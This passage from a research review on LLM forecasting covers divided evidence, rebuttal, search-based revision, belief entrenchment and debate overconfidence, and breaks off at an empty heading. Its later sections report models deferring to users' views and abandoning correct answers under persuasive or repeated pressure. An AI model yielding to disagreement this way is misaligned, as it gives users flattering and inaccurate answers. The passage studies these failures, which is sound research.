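Dividing evidence also creates a risk that the copy holding an important fact won't mention it. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2026) measured this with HiddenBench, a set of 65 decision tasks. In one task, four models choose where to send a town's residents in an evacuation. All four know that West City has supplied hotels, that East Town has shelter and volunteers, and that a mudslide blocks the walking trails to North Hill. Each also holds one private fact: the river is just below the bridge to West City, a dam upstream is about to release water, a supply truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town, or a large fire is blocking that truck. Together, these facts rule out West City and East Town, leaving North Hill, which is still reachable by road.

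Across 15 models, groups whose members each had only some of the facts chose correctly 30.1% of the time after discussion, while single models with all the facts did so 80.7% of the time. The best group, copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 67.1%. Discussion did help, since no model had averaged more than 22% beforehand. But the models tended to settle on the answer that the shared facts supported without asking what the others knew. Human groups had the same difficulty. On three of the tasks, their accuracy rose from 12.5% to 38.5% after discussion, compared with 60.4% for people who had all the facts.

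These results look like the opposite of InfoDelphi's, where a group with divided evidence beat a single model with all of it. Differences between the tasks probably explain this. In HiddenBench the shared facts are designed to mislead, whereas in InfoDelphi the shared extracts are the most relevant ones and usually help. GPT-4.1 also generated most of the HiddenBench tasks, and the researchers kept only those that it solved at least 80% of the time with all the facts and at most 20% of the time with some of them.

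The amount of material also differs. One model can easily consider the evacuation task's eleven short facts together, but a model given thirty extracts can miss the one that matters. On the sale whose market page revealed the answer, a single copy with all the evidence put the probability of "Yes" at 0.95, although a figure in the extracts contradicted it. The three InfoDelphi copies, which each had less to read, all cited that figure in their first answers. Two gave probabilities of 0.12 and 0.03, though the third gave 0.86. Dividing the evidence may therefore have helped partly by making each copy read its share more closely. If so, a few key facts are best given to every model, while a long set of documents might be better divided among them.

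### Does rebuttal only make forecasts more cautious?

A rebuttal can improve a forecaster's score without giving it any new information. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.95 on questions where the event happens 70% of the time. Its expected Brier score is 0.273, where lower is better. If it drops to 0.75 after any objection, sound or not, its expected score improves to 0.213. A simple formula that lowers the model's forecasts could achieve the same improvement without a rebuttal.

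*Why Multi-Agent Conversations Cannot Fix LLM Forecasting* (2025), which its web page presents as a senior thesis, tested this explanation on 483 questions from the prediction market Manifold. It used six Llama 3 and Qwen1.5 models, which were already old at the time. Twenty copies of a model talked in pairs over four rounds, in replies of at most 75 tokens. The comparison was a formula that moves every forecast towards 0.5,

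new forecast = (1 − λ) × old forecast + λ × 0.5,

where λ is the value that gives the best score on a separate set of questions.

Alone, every model scored worse than 0.25, the score for always forecasting 0.5. Conversation improved Qwen1.5-7B from 0.445 to 0.319 and Llama-3.1-8B from 0.342 to 0.275, both still worse than 0.25. (The thesis's main table gives Llama's first score as 0.282, but its appendix and the stated improvement of 19.7% both imply 0.342.) After the formula was applied, forecasts made with and without conversation scored nearly the same, between about 0.20 and 0.25. The thesis concludes that conversation only adds uncertainty.

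The algebra shows what this comparison can detect. Let C be the average of (p − 0.5)(y − 0.5), which is positive when forecasts lean the right way, and V the average of (p − 0.5)², which measures how far they stray from 0.5. With the best λ, the Brier score is

0.25 − C²/V.

Simple caution shrinks both C and V but leaves C²/V unchanged. A conversation that added information to the forecasts would raise C²/V and lower the score, so C²/V is a sensible way to separate information from caution.

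A score close to 0.25 means that C²/V is close to zero, so the forecasts contained almost no information either before or after the conversation. For Qwen1.5-7B, the best λ was 0.97, which shrinks a forecast of 0.99 to 0.515. Any two sets of forecasts will score about the same after that much shrinking. These models had little information to exchange, so the result can't show that better-informed models would gain nothing from rebuttal.

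Conversation did not reliably make forecasts more cautious. For Llama-3.1-70B, the best λ rose from 0.75 to 0.85 after conversation, so its forecasts needed more correction than before. This resembles the entrenchment other researchers have found on forecasting questions. Ten rounds of conversation were no better than four.

Caution also doesn't seem to explain the gain in Schneider and Schramm's mixed groups. Moving forecasts towards 0.5 pulls the log loss on every question towards 0.69, so the scores should have become less spread out, but they became slightly more spread out in all four conditions. If caution were enough, copies of one model should also have benefited, but they didn't. However, Schneider and Schramm did not apply a correction formula to the first forecasts, which would have been an easy and more direct check.

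More recent models may instead need their forecasts made more confident. Alur and colleagues found that the models in their system gave forecasts too close to 0.5, perhaps 0.60 where 0.85 was justified. They multiplied the log-odds of each final forecast by √3, which turns 0.70 into 0.81, and this improved the Brier score. A rebuttal that only added doubt would have made those forecasts worse.

But models can still be overconfident. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (Chai, Liao and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of GPT-5.5 on 126 short-term Polymarket questions. The model gave its favoured outcome a probability above 0.80 on about a third of the questions, and was right on only 79% of those. Because models can be overconfident or underconfident, an experimenter needs to fit a correction to the first forecasts before attributing any improvement to rebuttal.

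### Looking things up between revisions

A challenger with the same documents as the reviser soon runs out of new facts, but a search engine usually doesn't. Chai and colleagues studied agents that revise their forecasts in response to what they find online, with no opposing model. After following one line of research, the agent summarizes its current probabilities, evidence and remaining questions. The program then deletes the raw search results, and the agent continues from the summary. On one set of forecasting questions, agents repeated this cycle about four times per forecast.

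Chai and colleagues trained two versions of a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model by reinforcement learning, one with PPO and the other with GRPO. The reward came from a second model that judged the quality of the research and reasoning without access to the outcome. Among other things, it penalised changes in probability that the evidence didn't support. The table shows the Brier scores of the probabilities in the first and last summaries.

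| Questions | PPO agent, first | PPO agent, last | GRPO agent, first | GRPO agent, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench (229) | 0.200 | 0.160 | 0.176 | 0.183 |
| Polymarket (126) | 0.177 | 0.147 | 0.187 | 0.153 |
| FutureX (53) | 0.153 | 0.133 | 0.121 | 0.116 |

Forecasts improved in five of the six comparisons, some by far more than in Schneider and Schramm's experiment. The exception was the GRPO agent on ForecastBench, a benchmark that mixes prediction-market questions with questions about data series. Its average confidence (the probability it gave to the outcome it favoured) rose from 69.8% to 74.9%, but its score got slightly worse. Someone watching only the probabilities would have thought its research was going well. On the Polymarket questions, both agents' scores improved by about 0.03, while their confidence rose by only 1.6 points.

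The PPO agent's scores changed little over the last quarter of its research, so later searches may have helped less. The study did not compare one long investigation with an average of several short ones using the same total compute.

Two examples show agents revising their forecasts in response to specific information. One question asked whether Airbnb's share price would reach $188 during a particular week. The PPO agent found a high of $189.33 and forecast a probability of 0.98. It then found that only prices after the prediction market's creation counted, and lowered its forecast to 0.58, then 0.47, then 0.45. The answer was no. Another question asked whether a character would say "leprechaun" in an episode of a television series. The GRPO agent first forecast 0.04, but eventually raised this to 0.95 after finding that a central character was half leprechaun. The answer was yes.

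In both cases, the agent had also found and used the market price. Market prices on the 126 Polymarket questions had a Brier score of 0.134, better than any AI agent's score, so an agent could have improved by moving towards the price. Some of the gain from research may therefore come from the accuracy of human traders. The same could happen in a rebuttal experiment if the challenger can search, unless the experimenter blocks prediction-market websites.

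Search can also settle disagreements between forecasts. In the AIA Forecaster, ten agents research a question separately. A supervisor model reads their reasoning, identifies disagreements, and runs searches to resolve them, for instance by looking up how often similar events have happened. It then gives a new forecast and rates its confidence that the change is in the right direction. The new forecast replaces the average of the ten agents' forecasts only if that confidence is high. Alur and colleagues compared this method with simpler ways of combining forecasts, using 498 ForecastBench questions.

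| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| One forecast chosen at random | 0.1182 |
| Mean of ten forecasts | 0.1140 |
| Median of ten forecasts | 0.1138 |
| A model picks the best of the ten | 0.1191 |
| A model reads all ten and writes its own | 0.1168 |
| A supervisor searches to settle disagreements | 0.1125 |
| The full system, with the √3 correction | 0.1076 |

A model that read and weighed ten arguments did worse than a simple mean. Alur and colleagues found that it gave outliers too much weight. The supervisor that could check facts beat the mean by only 0.0015, and the paper reports no significance test for that difference. The correction formula contributed 0.0049, about three times as much.

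Search may not explain why the successful supervisor did better, because it could also fall back on the mean when its confidence was low. Li, Tao and colleagues built a version that kept this fallback but couldn't search beyond a fixed set of documents. It scored 0.247 on their questions, about the same as the median of five independent forecasts, which scored 0.245. This suggests that search mattered more than the fallback, although their version also used a different model and different questions.

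For rebuttal, this suggests asking the reviser to check a disputed fact before changing its forecast, and keeping the average of the independent forecasts unless the check gives a clear result.

### Calculating the new forecast from the arguments

Argument-graph methods use a fixed formula to set how far arguments move a probability, whereas every method so far leaves that decision to the model. The model lists arguments for and against a claim, along with any replies to them, and rates the strength of each from 0 to 1. The formula then calculates the result from these ratings, starting with the replies and working back to the claim.

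A common formula, called DF-QuAD, first combines all the objections to a claim. If their strengths are a₁, a₂ and so on, their combined strength is

A = 1 − (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)…

It combines the supporting arguments into S in the same way. If A is at least as large as S, the claim's starting value v becomes

v × (1 − (A − S)).

If S is larger, the value rises towards 1 by the corresponding fraction, to v + (1 − v)(S − A).

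In the tram example, v is 0.80. Suppose the missing safety certificate is rated 0.50 as an objection and a recent successful test run is rated 0.25 as support. The objection exceeds the support by 0.25, so the value falls to 0.80 × (1 − 0.25) = 0.60. If someone replies that the regulator normally issues certificates in the final week, and that reply is rated 0.40, the objection weakens to 0.50 × (1 − 0.40) = 0.30 and the value rises to 0.80 × (1 − 0.05) = 0.76. Anyone who disputes the final number can see which rating produced it, change that rating and recalculate. A stronger objection can never raise the value, which isn't guaranteed when a model states its own probability.

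However, the formula does not follow Bayes' rule. At a starting value of 0.80, the two original arguments have the effect of a likelihood ratio of 0.375. At 0.20, they reduce the value to 0.15, a ratio of about 0.71, and at 0.95, they reduce it to about 0.71, a ratio of 0.13. The same evidence counts much more against a confident "yes" than against a doubtful one. The result is better understood as a score for how well the claim survives the arguments, and someone who wants a probability would have to calibrate it against past outcomes.

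The formula also counts every argument on the list as separate. If the challenger adds its point about driver training, which rests on the same two late lines, and the model rates it at 0.20, the value falls from 0.60 to 0.52 despite there being no new information. Someone must therefore merge overlapping arguments first, which takes the judgement the formula was supposed to replace. Murphy's formula for search results had a similar problem and did worse than the model's own stated probabilities.

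## Drift towards the view already held

A reviser shows what He and colleagues call *belief entrenchment* if its revisions tend to move further in the direction it already leaned, whatever the rebuttals contain. A single revision can't establish this. Suppose the tram reviser moves from 0.80 to 0.88 after a rebuttal. It may have dismissed the objection, or it may have reasoned that a determined challenger would have found a better objection if there were one, which is a good reason to raise a forecast.

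Data from many exchanges can help distinguish these explanations. A rational reviser's changes average zero from any starting point (the martingale property), so forecasts that start high shouldn't tend to rise, nor should those that start low tend to fall.

Augenblick and Rabin found that a single sequence of predictions can be enough to reject rational updating if it has enough large swings, but never if its movements are all very small. A rational reviser can move towards certainty in small steps as long as a sudden large drop remains possible, and that drop may not have happened yet.

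### Measuring the drift with a slope

The *Martingale Score* of He and colleagues is the slope M of a straight line fitted to many revisions:

change in probability = M × first probability + constant.

A positive slope means that higher starting forecasts tend to rise more, or fall less, than lower ones. He et al. interpret a positive slope as entrenchment and a negative slope as the opposite. For a rational reviser, the slope is zero on average. These five invented revisions illustrate the calculation.

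| First probability | After rebuttal | Change | First probability minus average | Product of last two columns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.15 | −0.05 | −0.30 | 0.015 |
| 0.40 | 0.43 | +0.03 | −0.10 | −0.003 |
| 0.50 | 0.44 | −0.06 | 0.00 | 0.000 |
| 0.60 | 0.63 | +0.03 | +0.10 | 0.003 |
| 0.80 | 0.85 | +0.05 | +0.30 | 0.015 |

The products add up to 0.030 and the squares of the fourth column add up to 0.20, so the slope is 0.030/0.20 = 0.15. The fitted line predicts that a forecast of 0.80 will rise by 0.15 × 0.30 = 0.045 and a forecast of 0.20 will fall by the same amount. The standard error is about 0.10, so five revisions are far too few to distinguish this slope from zero.

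### Scores for solitary reasoning and for debate

He and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Maverick, all now well behind the best. The models were given three kinds of question: forecasting questions from Metaculus and Polymarket, opinions posted for others to challenge on the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and whether a machine-learning conference would accept a paper, given its abstract and reviews. Each model either reasoned alone step by step, a technique called *chain of thought*, or debated a copy of itself that took the opposing position.

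The researchers had GPT-4o read each transcript and assign a probability to every step, rather than asking the models themselves. Each technique had 18 scores for each kind of question, because each of the six models ran under three system prompts.

| Questions | Chain of thought, average score | Significantly positive | Debate, average score | Significantly positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | 0.037 | 15 of 18 | −0.010 | 0 of 18 |
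| r/ChangeMyView | 0.102 | 18 of 18 | 0.072 | 4 of 18 |
| Paper acceptance | 0.057 | 15 of 18 | 0.143 | 11 of 18 |

(The paper gives 0.086 for chain of thought on paper acceptance, which matches the average if one ignores the minus signs on three of the scores.)

With chain of thought, 51 of the 54 scores were positive. A slope of 0.037 applies to a single step, which in chain of thought is one paragraph, so small shifts can accumulate. If every step had this slope and the line crossed zero at 0.5, a forecast of 0.80 would reach about 0.93 after ten paragraphs without the model having learned anything new.

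The forecasting debates are the part of the table most relevant to repeated rebuttal, and they show no clear entrenchment. Twelve of the 18 scores were slightly negative, and none was distinguishable from zero. But debate scores were noisier than the others, so modest entrenchment in the forecasting debates remains possible. On r/ChangeMyView, for example, a debate score of 0.094 for GPT-4o was not significant, while a chain-of-thought score of 0.067 was.

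He and colleagues conclude from a regression over all the conditions that debate reduces entrenchment. But for predictions of paper acceptance, debate had the higher entrenchment score in 13 of 18 comparisons. A turn in a debate probably contains more argument than a paragraph of solitary reasoning, so the scores per step may not be comparable.

A system prompt that encouraged critical thinking made little difference to the average score, which was 0.072 with that prompt and 0.075 with no system prompt. The score was 0.082 with a prompt that told the model to "exclusively emphasize arguments in favor of your existing belief".

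On the forecasting questions, conditions with larger Martingale Scores tended to have worse Brier scores. For chain of thought, the fitted Brier score was slightly better than that of always answering 0.5 when the Martingale Score was zero, and worse when it was 0.04. The association remained after He and colleagues controlled for the model, prompt, technique and kind of question.

This is weaker evidence that entrenchment harms accuracy than it seems. The analysis used the absolute value of the Martingale Score, so it treated slopes of −0.04 and +0.04 as the same. It also doesn't show what caused the bad forecasts. A prompt that forbids opposing arguments could raise the slope and separately make a model overlook important facts. He and colleagues did not show a link between the score and accuracy for predictions of paper acceptance.

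### Where the slope misleads

A reviser that never changes its forecast has a slope of exactly zero, the same as a perfectly rational one. The Martingale Score detects movement towards the existing view, but not a failure to move away from it. To detect that failure, an experimenter has to know what the right revision would have been.

Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026), in *DERELAB*, built conversations in which a formal procedure determines the right answer after every turn. Each conversation starts with general rules about things with invented names, so that models can't rely on memory. Later turns add facts that support or defeat a conclusion. Nearly all of the nine models were more accurate when a new fact supported the "yes" they had just given than when it defeated that answer. Several correctly reported that a fact weakened the conclusion but did not withdraw it.

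A model that always repeated its last answer would show a very large gap on this test, even though its Martingale Score would be zero. But some of the gap may come from difficulty rather than bias, because withdrawing a conclusion requires working out what the new fact overrides and keeping it doesn't.

Noise in the measured probabilities pushes the slope down. If the judge reads a first probability as 0.05 too high, the same error makes the change that follows look 0.05 too low. Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, showed that the measured slope for a rational reviser then tends towards

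−σ² / (V + σ²),

where σ² is the variance of the noise and V is the variance of the true first probabilities. If the true probabilities have a standard deviation of 0.20 and the noise has one of 0.05, the slope comes out at −0.06. That error is larger than the average forecasting score for chain of thought. The positive scores that He and colleagues found may therefore understate the entrenchment, and the slightly negative ones in forecasting debates may hide a true slope of zero or above.

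Akke and colleagues' correction uses the probability from one step earlier to predict the change, because the noise in that earlier probability is separate from the noise in the change. In a simulation of a perfectly rational agent, the ordinary slope was −0.035 and the corrected one was 0.002, indistinguishable from zero. The correction assumes that errors at different steps are independent, which may not hold if a judge repeatedly misreads the same argument. An exchange with only one rebuttal has no earlier step, but an experimenter could collect two independent first forecasts and use one to predict the change from the other.

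Akke and colleagues found negative slopes even after this correction. They had five recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, choose chemistry and biology experiments in batches and see the results of each batch. All five overreacted to the results, most of all after the first batch. The models studied by He and colleagues received no new data, and they drifted the other way, towards the view they already held. This suggests that rebuttals with new facts and rebuttals without them could produce opposite errors. The comparison is loose, because the two studies used different models and tasks, and only one corrected for noise.

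Another problem is that the probabilities come from GPT-4o reading the transcript, not from the model that wrote it. GPT-4o was told to give its own assessment as an independent observer, so its scores describe how a reader's probability changes over the course of the text. In the debates, neither copy was revising a forecast. Other judge models agreed fairly well with GPT-4o, with correlations of about 0.75 to 0.78, and two people who rated about 20 problems each reached 0.88 and 0.72. This agreement shows that different readers react similarly to the same text, but not that the model that wrote it would have given those probabilities. Asking the reviser for a probability in every round avoids the problem.

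The slope can also be positive when every forecast moves against its own leaning. Suppose one reviser goes from 0.60 to 0.50 and another from 0.90 to 0.88. Both became less confident, but the higher forecast fell less, so the slope is +0.27. Augenblick and Rabin's comparison of movement with uncertainty reduction gives the opposite verdict here, because it measures leanings from 0.5 instead of from the average first forecast. When the average first forecast is 0.5, the two tests agree, and the average excess movement equals

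−2 × M × (variance of the first probabilities).

For the five invented revisions, this is −2 × 0.15 × 0.04 = −0.012, which means the forecasts moved too little for the certainty they gained. Researchers should report both measures when most first forecasts in an experiment lie on the same side of 0.5.

Moving forecasts further from 0.5 can improve them. Alur and colleagues improved their system's Brier score by applying a √3 correction to its overcautious forecasts. If that correction were treated as a revision of forecasts of 0.30 and 0.70, its slope would be about 0.56, which would count as extreme entrenchment. A positive slope shows that the first and later forecasts are inconsistent, but an experimenter needs the outcomes to tell which are wrong.

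Some philosophers would deny that predictable drift is always irrational. The essay *polarization is not standard bayesian* describes someone with no political opinions who considers two conservative claims, one about abortion and one about guns. He thinks each is 50% likely and sees no connection between them, so he also thinks it 50% likely that they are both true or both false. But he knows that most people who become political accept both claims or reject both, and so come to believe that the claims are either both true or both false. In this example, he should expect his probability for that belief to rise to at least 56%.

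According to the essay, people who are reasonably unsure what the rational opinion is can violate the martingale property without being irrational. The same might apply to a language model that has low confidence in its first reading of the evidence. This makes the slope weaker evidence of bad reasoning. Still, a forecaster that can predict the direction of its own revisions should check whether adjusting its first forecast would improve its score.

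### Confidence in winning the argument

Debating models can become more confident while reading objections to their arguments. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025) reports 60 debates among ten models on six policy motions. Each debate had an opening speech, a rebuttal and a closing speech. After each speech, both models privately estimated their own chance of winning, from 0 to 100. In three further sets of 60 debates, each model debated a copy of itself.

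| Debaters | After opening | After rebuttal | After closing | Debates in which both sides ended above 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9% | 77.7% | 83.3% | 61.7% |
| Copies, told their opponent was equally capable | 64.1% | 69.1% | 75.2% | 35.0% |
| Copies, also told their chance was exactly 50% | 50.0% | 55.8% | 57.1% | 0% |
| Copies, with both numbers visible to both sides | 63.5% | 69.4% | 74.2% | 33.3% |

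If confidence had been accurate, these averages would all have been 50%, however good the arguments were and whichever side won. Each debate has one winner, so if one side has a 70% chance of winning, the other has 30%, and the two average 50%. An advantage for one side of the motion wouldn't change this, because every debate includes both sides.

The calculation also doesn't require knowing who won. This matters because Prasad and Nguyen's AI judges disagreed with one another and sometimes gave different verdicts on the same debate. Each model wrote its closing speech before seeing its opponent's, but that doesn't justify a higher average either, because a well-calibrated debater would allow for a speech it hadn't yet read.

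The rise also occurred without a high starting point. In the condition with stated odds, models began at the correct average of 50.0% and ended at 57.1%. Most of the increase came between the first two speeches, and the further 1.3-point rise after the closing speech was not statistically significant.

A prompt can remove much of this rise. When Prasad and Nguyen told models to consider why their opponent could win as well as why they themselves would, average confidence rose only from 67.0% to 70.1%. The final figure was still 20 points too high, so the instruction mainly stopped the overconfidence from growing.

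Confidence in winning is different from belief in a claim. A challenger assigned to argue that the tram line will open late might put its chance of winning at 83% because it expects to argue well, while still giving the line a 70% chance of opening on time. The models in Prasad and Nguyen's experiment may not have given sincere estimates either. They were asked to think of the numbers as bets in dollars, and some wrote in their private reasoning that they were choosing a bet strategically. The experiment shows that models misjudge how an argument is going, which could make an assigned challenger's confidence useless to a reviser, but it doesn't show that a reviser will become entrenched about the event itself.

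In Vamosi and Forkert's debates about cause and effect, confidence did refer to the answer. Models that defended their answers didn't lower their confidence after criticism, and models that changed sides often became more confident in the opponent's answer. Part of this apparent entrenchment may have been justified, because accuracy rose during the debates and average confidence should have risen with it. The prompt had also told the models to be confident, and neither ever reported confidence below 60%.

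Rational updating can raise a model's confidence in whichever answer it currently favours. In the earlier example, the reviser's probability of "yes" moved from 0.60 to either 0.36 or 0.84, with equal chances. At 0.36 it favours "no" with 64% confidence, so its average confidence in its favoured answer rose from 60% to 74%, although its average probability of "yes" stayed at 0.60. An experimenter testing for entrenchment must therefore track the probability of one fixed claim instead of the model's confidence in its latest answer.

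### Drift with no opponent

A model's probabilities can also drift when nobody is arguing with it. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B answer the same multiple-choice question many times in one list, with its previous answers in context. They could calculate the exact probability the model gave each option before every answer, so they didn't need a judge.

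The model's earlier answers add no information about the question, so its probabilities should not have changed on average. On a common-sense question, however, they drifted over roughly the first five answers and then levelled off. The drift was much smaller when Kim and colleagues put five independently sampled answers in the prompt before the list began. They suggest that a longer list better indicates to the model how uncertain it is, which keeps the next probability close to the previous one.

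Probabilities that had settled were not necessarily more accurate. Kim and colleagues turned each long list into a prediction by counting how often each option appeared, then compared it with the probabilities they got by asking the question once. They calculated Brier scores by summing over all the options, as Brier did.

| Questions | Accuracy, asked once | Accuracy, long list | Brier, asked once | Brier, long list | Log loss, asked once | Log loss, long list |
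|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense | 78.0% | 50.0% | 0.345 | 0.643 | 3.04 | 1.52 |
| School science | 80.5% | 62.6% | 0.298 | 0.522 | 2.45 | 1.12 |
| Exam questions | 61.2% | 46.0% | 0.563 | 0.625 | 5.49 | 1.25 |

The long list worsened accuracy and the Brier score on all three sets of questions. Log loss improved, probably because the model was extremely confident in some of its wrong answers when asked once, and the list spread its probability over more options. With five sampled answers in the prompt, accuracy returned to about the level of asking once. The drop in accuracy may therefore come partly from the unusual request to write a list, and less from repetition itself.

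Kim and colleagues also trained the model so that its early probabilities matched its later ones. This greatly reduced the drift, but they warn that it does not guarantee calibration.

Llama-3.1-8B is a small model, and writing a list of letters is very different from answering an argued rebuttal. But drift that lasts for several answers suggests that a control in which the model reconsiders its answer only once is too short for a longer exchange. The control should have as many rounds as the exchange.

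## Overshoot and the loss of correct answers

A revision overshoots when it is larger than the evidence in the rebuttal warrants. In the earlier worked example, a compelling rebuttal had a likelihood ratio of 0.375 and should have lowered the reviser's probability from 0.60 to 0.36. A reviser that drops to 0.15 has overshot, even if the claim turns out to be false.

*Deference* means revising an answer because someone disagrees, whatever their argument says. It is defined by the cause of the revision, not its size. Suppose the tram reviser drops from 0.80 to 0.60 after reading about the missing certificate, but would have dropped as far if the challenger had written only "I disagree". The new number may be right, but the argument didn't cause the revision. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) measures deference in moral advice by comparing a model's judgement with the one it gives when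 it doesn't know the user's view. On a scale where 0.5 means that the user's view makes no difference, Llama 4 Scout scored 0.56.

A reviser can lose a correct answer without making either error. Suppose the reviser in the worked example gives each of 100 claims a probability of 0.60, and 60 of them are true. Compelling rebuttals appear against 18 of the true claims, and a rational reviser switches to "no" on all 18. It also switches on 32 of the 40 false claims, so its accuracy rises from 60% to 74%. The number of correct answers abandoned therefore means little without the number of wrong answers corrected, and several experiments report only the first.

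### Advice with a known accuracy

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025), Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues measured overshoot by giving a model advice with a known likelihood ratio. The model first chose between two possible latitudes for a city. In a second prompt, the researchers told it that another model, with a stated accuracy from 50% to 100%, had chosen the same answer or the opposite one. In a neutral condition, they withheld the other model's answer. They also either showed the first model its own earlier answer or replaced it with "xx". The researchers had invented the other model, so they could pair any advice with any question.

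Most of the results come from Gemma 3 12B, a small open model that answered 2,000 questions in each of 36 conditions. Kumaran and colleagues measured its confidence using the probabilities it assigned to the two answer letters, which they calibrated on 40,000 questions.

If the adviser is right with probability a, opposing advice should multiply the odds of the first answer by (1 − a)/a. At 70% accuracy, opposing advice should lower a confidence of 0.80 to 0.63, and supporting advice should raise it to 0.90. When the first answer was hidden, opposing advice moved Gemma's confidence 2.58 times as far as it would have moved an ideal observer's, and supporting advice moved it 1.095 times as far. In the same example, those ratios would give a confidence of 0.37 after opposing advice and 0.91 after supporting advice, so opposing advice would make the model change its answer when it should only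 have become less sure.

Kumaran and colleagues calculated the ratio separately for each trial, and trials in which the right change is tiny can inflate it. The average error in the final confidence doesn't have this problem and shows the same asymmetry. Gemma's confidence in its first answer was 0.30 too low after opposing advice and 0.05 too high after supporting advice.

The overshoot is easiest to see in the confidence at which Gemma switched answers. A rational reviser switches only if its confidence in its own answer is lower than the adviser's accuracy, but Gemma usually switched at much higher confidence than that. The last column of the table gives the weight the advice must have had for Gemma to be undecided at that point.

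| Adviser's accuracy | Rational reviser switches below | Gemma usually switched below | Correct weight against the first answer | Implied weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 | 1 | 3.3 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 | 1.5 | 11.5 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 | 2.3 | 24 |

An adviser with 50% accuracy on a two-way question is no better than a coin toss. Gemma had this information in its prompt but still deferred to the adviser, treating its disagreement as fairly strong evidence.

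The advice contained only an answer and an accuracy figure, with no argument, so the experiment doesn't show how much a model would change its prediction after reading about a missing safety certificate. But Akke and colleagues found that models also overreacted to the results of chemistry and biology experiments, so overshoot is not limited to bare advice.

### How one model can be stubborn and suggestible

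Showing Gemma its first answer produced the opposite bias. After opposing advice, Gemma changed 85.0% of its answers when the first answer was hidden and 39.2% when it was visible. The table shows how far its final confidence in the first answer was above or below the ideal observer's.

| Advice | First answer hidden | First answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | +0.21 |
| Supporting | +0.05 | +0.09 |
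| Opposing | −0.30 | +0.09 |

Gemma's confidence was almost exactly right when it received no advice and its earlier answer was hidden. Seeing that answer raised its confidence by about 0.21, although the answer contained no new information about the city. After Kumaran and colleagues subtracted this boost, they found that opposing advice moved Gemma's confidence twice as far as it should have. When Gemma saw both its earlier answer and opposing advice, the two errors nearly cancelled, and the model seemed to underreact slightly to the advice.

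The same model can seem both stubborn and easily swayed because it overvalues an answer for being its own and also overvalues disagreement. Which error is larger depends partly on what the prompt shows. Even when revisions are about the right size on average, both errors may be large, and they may not cancel out on any particular question.

The boost depends on the answer being presented as the model's own. When the prompt attributed the visible answer to a different model, Gemma changed 33.2% of answers, about the same as the 31.3% it changed when the answer was hidden. In a separate test, Gemma had to say which of two numbers was even, and the researchers sometimes replaced its visible answer with the wrong one. It changed 74.5% of the replaced answers but only 8.8% of its own, so it was not simply copying the visible answer. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*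 found a similar bias in six open models, which gave their own answers up to 26% more confidence than identical answers from a user.

Gemma 3 27B and GPT-4o showed both errors. OpenAI's o1-preview also kept visible answers too often, but its token probabilities weren't available, so Kumaran and colleagues could not measure its overshoot. All these models are now old. The results may also not apply directly to a forecast that a model writes as a number, because *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) found that stated confidence mainly reflects how committed a model is to its answer.

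### When models give up correct answers

A rebuttal usually contains reasons, and wrong reasons can make a model abandon many correct answers. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) had seven models answer exam questions. Whenever a model was right, they showed it an argument for a wrong option and asked again. Each argument was written by a model instructed to defend that option, as an assigned challenger would. The prompt presented the argument as reasoning that supported another choice, without claiming that anyone disagreed.

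Qwen3.5-35B abandoned 17.5% of its correct answers, GPT-5.1 23.4% and Llama-3.1-8B 97.3%. The length of the argument made little difference on average. Models abandoned 48.4% of correct answers after one sentence and 50.2% after ten. The subject mattered much more, with models abandoning 20.9% of correct answers in elementary mathematics and 80.8% in moral disputes, probably because they can check a calculation but not a moral judgement.

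Telling a model that it had written the opposing argument in an earlier session raised the rate by 7.1 points on average and by 18.7 points for Qwen3.5-4B. This fits the ownership effect that Kumaran and colleagues found. Models seem to give more weight to text presented as their own earlier output, even when it argues against the answer they have just given.

Nikeghbal and colleagues did not test a bare statement of the wrong option, so some of these losses may be deference rather than persuasion. They also did not test whether the models would have corrected wrong answers as readily. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) found signs of both deference and persuasion. Rebuttals with more reasoning persuaded models more often, whether or not the reasoning was correct. But a casually confident assertion could also persuade a model 84.5% of the time, and it caused both good and bad changes. Argument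 quality had some influence. In a sample of 319 disagreements, successful rebuttals scored 0.89 points higher than the original answers on a 25-point scale.

More recent models usually keep their correct answers under pressure when they can check the claim. In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) had a scripted user push a wrong answer for three turns against eight models with reasoning switched off. The models ended up adopting it in only 1.3% of conversations about well-established facts. On logic puzzles, the rate was 6.4% when one clue was enough to refute the wrong answer and 48.0% when a model had to combine 12 or 16. Each easy question was paired with a hard one about the same puzzle, so puzzle length cannot explain the difference.

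When models conceded on hard puzzles, they mostly hadn't known the right answer to begin with. A model adopted the user's wrong answer 3.5% of the time on hard puzzles it reliably solved in other conversations, and 35.5% of the time on those it reliably failed. Following a confident user may be sensible for a model that can't solve the puzzle, if such users are often right. The users in this experiment were always wrong, so the rate measures how suggestible the models were, but not whether they misjudged the evidence.

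Forecasts are more like the hard puzzles than the facts, because a reviser can't verify its forecast of 0.80 before the event. It can check some of a challenger's claims, such as whether the regulator has issued a certificate, but it can't check the challenger's overall probability in the same way.

The first challenge accounted for 84.0% of the wrong or unsupported answers that models endorsed at the end, the second for 9.3% and the third for 6.6%. Fallacious and emotional appeals worked slightly less well than plain repetition. These results suggest that overshoot from mere disagreement happens mainly in the first round, but they don't show that later rounds are safe. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that models' belief updates became less consistent with Bayes' rule as an interaction went on.

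### Debate against revision alone

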